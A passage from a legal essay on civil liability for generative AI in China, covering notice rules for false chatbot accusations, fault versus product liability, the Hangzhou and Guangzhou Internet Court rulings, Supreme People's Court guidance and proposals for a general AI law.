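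Xu's version fits her situation best. A screenshot or chat log is enough to identify the content, and Xu does not require the notice to come from the victim, so the parent could have sent it. The provider must then try to prevent the accusation from recurring. Where a forum would take measures against the author of a post, the provider would direct them at the chatbot's users. It could, for example, warn them or restrict someone who had deliberately coaxed the model into the accusation. How much it has to do depends on its business model and the state of the technology. The firm with the homework chatbot can filter answers, but it may be unable to retrain a model it only rents.

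Xu would also put a time limit on the duty. This is sensible for providers, which would otherwise have to maintain an ever longer list of filters, but the accusation could reappear in a new version of the model after the limit has passed.

Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, suggests that the provider send a correction to parents who have already read the accusation, or publish one on a dedicated page. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot company could in principle reach exactly the people who saw the false answer. But Article 11 of the Measures forbids it to unlawfully keep records that identify its users, so it may no longer know who those people are.

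The teacher has another option, whether the provider is an author or a carrier. Article 11 also requires providers to handle individuals' requests to correct or delete their personal information, and does not limit this to users of the service. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, would presume fault where a personal information processor is responsible for a false statement, so the provider would have to show that it had taken care. Whether a model processes personal information at all may depend on the stage, and Mo (2025), in *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models*, examines data collection and conversations with users separately. Even if the teacher wins that argument, correction would be difficult because the model has no separate file on her that the provider could edit.

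The missing counter-notice would matter most if the accusation were true. The author of a forum post has a reason to defend it, but the parent has little reason to defend a chatbot's answer, and the provider loses almost nothing by suppressing it. A teacher who had stolen the money could use the procedure to keep the theft out of the chatbot's answers, unless the provider examined her evidence carefully. Xu may be right that this risk doesn't justify abandoning the notice rule, but it is a good reason to require more proof from the sender of a notice.

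## Civil liability for AI output, the legal status of AI and a general AI law

Searches also turned up no statement by Xue on who should be liable for harmful AI output, whether AI can be a civil subject, or whether China needs a general AI law. Judges and other scholars have taken positions on all three.

### Fault or product liability

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, and the patient ends up in hospital. Under fault liability, the patient has to prove that the provider was careless, without having seen how it trained or tested its model. Under product liability, the patient would have to prove only that the chatbot had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

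The case for product liability rests on who can best carry the loss. A provider knows that its model will give some dangerous answers, even if it can't predict which ones, and it can spread the cost over all its users. If ten million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them lose 5,000 yuan each, full compensation costs half a yuan per user. Under fault liability, those 1,000 people bear the loss themselves whenever the provider took ordinary care. Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, recommended legislating along the lines of product liability, combined with different rules for different levels of risk, at a Beijing seminar covered by 新京报 (2026) in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？*

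*生成式人工智能侵权责任认定路径探析*, an article on establishing liability for generative AI, favors fault-based liability. It argues that a chatbot is an interactive service that keeps changing with new data and updates, while traditional products are uniform. This is only partly right, because everyone who uses a given version gets the same model, even though the answers differ. The article also argues that AI output creates a "virtual risk", which does not fit the "physical defect" that the Product Quality Law requires. But the statute defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property and does not use the word "physical". A tenfold overdose fits that definition fairly well, if the chatbot counts as a product at all, but a false accusation that a teacher committed theft fits it badly because it endangers neither her body nor her property.

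A better reason for fault liability is that nobody can write a quality standard for answers to every possible question, whereas an engineer can test whether a kettle leaks current. A provider that had to pay for every harmful answer might refuse all medical questions, including those its chatbot would have answered correctly. Fault liability has a similar weakness if courts define due care badly. The article in Xihua University's journal warns that the duty of care is hard to set because models are opaque and keep changing, so providers either become overcautious or escape liability.

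Presuming fault would be a compromise, since the provider has the test records and could use them to show that it was careful. But Zhu would apply the presumption only to personal information processors. This could help the teacher but not the patient, because a wrong dose is not personal information.

Even a victim who proves fault may not receive much. Xu Wei argues that damages should be modest and should not normally cover distress, because a provider is merely negligent when its model generates an infringing answer and few people usually see the answer. Xu would also exclude downstream losses from the infringing content. If these include losses caused by a parent forwarding the accusation to the whole class, the provider would not have to compensate the teacher for most of the lost pupils. This is hard to justify when the forwarding was foreseeable, though the parent might also be liable.

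### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court had to decide whether a chatbot can make a binding promise and which liability rule applies to its mistakes. On 29 June 2025, a user who had registered with a general-purpose chat app that March asked it about applying to a university. The app gave false information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, its replies still stated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the content was wrong. After the user pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the app's output acknowledged the error and suggested a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did sue, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app.

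The company replied that text from a model does not express anyone's intention to be bound, that the company had taken due care, and that the user had lost nothing. The court agreed on all three points.

In Chinese civil law, a promise is binding only if it is a declaration of intent, an outward expression of the will to create legal rights or duties. Only a civil subject can make such a declaration, and the Civil Code recognises natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and organisations without legal personality such as partnerships as civil subjects. An AI system is none of these, so the app could not bind itself.

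The user could still argue that the app had made the promise on the company's behalf. The court rejected this for four reasons:

- An AI system without civil status cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model to form or communicate its own intentions.
- Ordinary social attitudes and business practice did not give the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
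- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

The first reason is too broad to decide such cases alone. An online shop's ordering software also has no civil status, but Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law binds a party that uses an automated system to make a contract. The second reason is much stronger, because this company offered a general chat service and had not set up the model to negotiate compensation. If a shop used a chatbot to approve refunds, the same reasoning could favour the customer.

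Civil status for AI would not have helped the user much. The app had no money, so a judgment against it would have been worthless unless the law also required the company to fund it, and suing the company directly would then be simpler. Pan similarly holds that legal subjects need not be human, because the category mainly serves to settle who is responsible, which has no necessary connection with intelligence. He considers the question premature and would treat AI as an object for now. The court also denied AI civil status but, unlike Pan, rejected product liability.

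### What the Hangzhou court expected of a provider

The court applied fault liability to the user's tort claim because the Interim Measures regulate generative AI as a service, and a general chat app has neither a specific purpose nor a workable quality standard. It also found that the information the app generates is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot adequately foresee or control it. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry.

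These reasons are convincing for a false campus address but less so for an overdose. The point about foresight is also weaker than it looks, because a provider can estimate how many answers will be wrong without knowing which ones, just as a kettle manufacturer can with faulty kettles.

The court then divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. The provider must strictly review its output for harmful or illegal content that the law forbids. It must also warn users conspicuously that answers can be wrong, and give an immediate warning when important interests are at stake. Finally, it must use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more reliable, and take greater care where someone's safety is at risk. The provider does not have to guarantee that every ordinary answer is correct.

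The company had placed warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court considered these measures sufficient and found no fault.

The claim would probably have failed even if the company had been careless. The user claimed a purely economic loss, meaning lost money without harm to the body, property or a specific right such as reputation. Chinese tort law gives weaker protection against such losses. The user also had no evidence of a loss, and the false information had not affected any decision. Liang describes the result as a fault-based framework tailored to AI risk and aligned with the Interim Measures.

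The teacher's case would differ because the Civil Code protects reputation by name, so she would not face the objection about purely economic loss. The warnings would also matter less, because the parent saw them and she did not. A notice that answers may be wrong might make the parent more sceptical, but it cannot count as the teacher's acceptance of the risk. She could also argue that a false accusation is forbidden content, which the provider had to review strictly. The Hangzhou court did not have to decide how strict that review must be when the provider cannot know that the accusation is false.

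Other courts had already ruled on AI and personal rights. Xu mentions judgments on an AI companion, an AI-generated voice and face-swapping, but notes that none of these cases had been labelled a generative AI case when the article appeared in 2025.

### Why the Guangzhou provider lost

The Guangzhou Internet Court had ruled against a provider in February 2024. The company ran a website with a paid drawing function that used another firm's model. A business with exclusive Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero, asked the site for pictures of him and received recognisable ones. The court held that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character.

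The company was at fault because it had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The Interim Measures or the rules they refer to require all three, and the court used these requirements to judge how careful the company should have been. The claimant asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, including its costs.

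The court also ordered the company to filter requests so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce the character. It did not order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) finds no representative decision yet on whether developers may train models on copyrighted works.

Both courts required fault before awarding compensation, so the different outcomes do not show that they disagree about the basic rule. The Guangzhou claimant had an exclusive right that the pictures plainly infringed, while the Hangzhou user had lost nothing. The Hangzhou company had also taken precautions that the Guangzhou company had neglected. But the Guangzhou ruling is stricter for providers than the copyright judgments Ma, Xu and Wu describe, in which AI platforms do not infringe directly.

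A provider could treat the two rulings as a checklist and add a warning, a label and a complaints form, but these inexpensive measures do little to stop a model from making up crimes. The Hangzhou court's third requirement is more demanding because the industry's usual measures improve over time, so a provider still relying on its 2025 safeguards in 2028 might be careless. To apply this standard, courts will need technical evidence held mostly by the companies they are judging.

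Countries without rules like the Interim Measures can also base a provider's liability on whether it took due care. *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (呉楠, 2025) discusses a Chinese case on AI-generated Ultraman images and argues that Japan could reasonably hold a provider liable under existing law for neglecting its duty of care.

Copyright disputes also raise the question of who made the output. *China GenAI Litigation Update* reports that recent decisions suggest a user can own the copyright in AI output if their inputs show enough original expression. A provider may therefore infringe copyright by generating a picture whose author, if it has one, is the user. User authorship and provider infringement are compatible, since a user who types only "Ultraman" adds nothing original, while the provider's system supplies the recognisable character. Neither requires the AI to be a legal subject.

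### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

The SPC Opinions of September 2026 could have settled whether all lower courts should follow the Hangzhou court. An explainer on the People's Daily website illustrates the Opinions with three cases, none of which concerns compensation for a chatbot's false answer. In one, a company that had spent almost three years collecting voice recordings found part of its dataset on another company's website. Under the Opinions, courts should protect developers' interests in lawfully obtained data in such disputes.

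The explainer's other two cases concern people who used AI. In one, someone used AI to fabricate a news report of a fire at an industrial park in Zhejiang. The SPC Opinions direct courts to punish fraud, insult, defamation and similar acts committed with AI when they amount to crimes. In the other, a drunk driver asked for a lighter sentence because his car's automated driving function was on. The SPC Opinions also provide for criminal liability when a driver fits a device to evade the car's monitoring and causes an accident that amounts to a crime.

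The guidance on lawsuits also leaves responsibility with people. Zhao explains that anyone who uses AI to prepare court filings must check the laws and cases it cites, disclose the use of AI and answer for the result, even if the software invented a precedent. Fabricating evidence with AI can lead to fines or detention, or to prosecution if it is a crime. The guidance is consistent with the Hangzhou court's refusal to give AI civil status, but it does not determine what a provider owes someone its AI falsely accuses.

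Zhao also reports that the Supreme People's Court left some issues open because of significant disagreement during drafting, and concluded that it needed more judicial experience. This is a sensible reason to wait, since the Hangzhou and Guangzhou cases involved very little money and no serious injury. But if the court waits, the first person injured by a chatbot's medical advice may have to pay for the lawsuit that clarifies the rule.

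### Whether China needs a general AI law

A statute could settle the liability rule directly, which neither the Interim Measures nor the SPC Opinions can do. The best-known proposal is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which a group of legal scholars including Zhang and Yang circulated as a preliminary draft. It specifies situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI. It would also permit training on copyrighted material in most cases and protect content that people create with AI's help.

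Academics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a rival proposal, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law. Like the Zhang and Yang draft, it has no legal force. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, it would create a dedicated regulator, license high-risk AI activities and set separate duties for foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on. Legal 500 describes the Zhang and Yang draft as a risk-based proposal with a fuller liability framework.

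According to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法*, a 2024 symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, most scholars had come to favour faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Protection for providers is one point of disagreement. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports that an updated academic proposal would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI providers. This would give companies more certainty, but it could make it harder for the teacher to recover losses she suffered before she complained.

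Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, argues that the time for a unified AI law has not fully come, because lawmakers are still changing how they think about legislation and law can respond to technology only late and to a limited extent. He adds that a unified law for a new field needs something new to regulate and a coherent system for regulating it. He would build that system on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, which he thinks develop together.

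In Fudan University's interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu, a researcher at the university, says that an all-encompassing AI law is "by no means the best path". He would revise existing rules quickly and in small steps, and suggests reconsidering the filing system through which nearly 800 models had passed. He cites the EU's AI Act as a warning, because its high-risk rules have been difficult to apply and later changes will be hard to make. He also says that no country makes developers of foundation models bear unlimited joint liability, and that most liability falls on products and applications. Under that approach, the teacher would usually sue the firm that offers the homework chatbot, and that firm might not have much money.

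Xue answered similar complaints about the e-commerce bill by saying that the law should regulate legal relationships, not business models. That answer works less well for AI, because scholars still dispute whether the provider relates to a victim as an author, a carrier or a manufacturer.

The case for legislating sooner is that courts have to decide disputes whether or not a statute is ready. Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, told the Beijing seminar that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability add to companies' compliance costs. He wants a systematic law under which companies bear responsibility in proportion to their conduct and their ability to control the technology. Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called in September 2026 for faster work on a basic AI law, as 陈彬 (2026) reports in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*.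 He is concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. He would require ways to identify, authorise and control them and to record what they do.

Mei's objections are more persuasive against a complete code than against a short rule on compensation. Lawmakers could amend the Civil Code to place the burden of proof on providers in certain cases, without first deciding how to license models or regulate training data. A narrow amendment would also be easier to correct if it proved too strict. But it would do little to address Li's concern about agents, which may need technical standards as well as compensation rules.

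The government has moved more slowly than the academic drafters. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the legislature, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. *中国人工智能立法* (June 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, describes China as committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting. It warns against basing the law on a list of risks, because AI systems differ in what they can do and where people use them.

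In early November 2026, Yang Xiangbin, who heads the Justice Ministry's bureau for public legal services, told a conference in Beijing that China should advance AI-related legislation, according to 新京报's *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026). The report does not mention a published bill or a date for a first reading.
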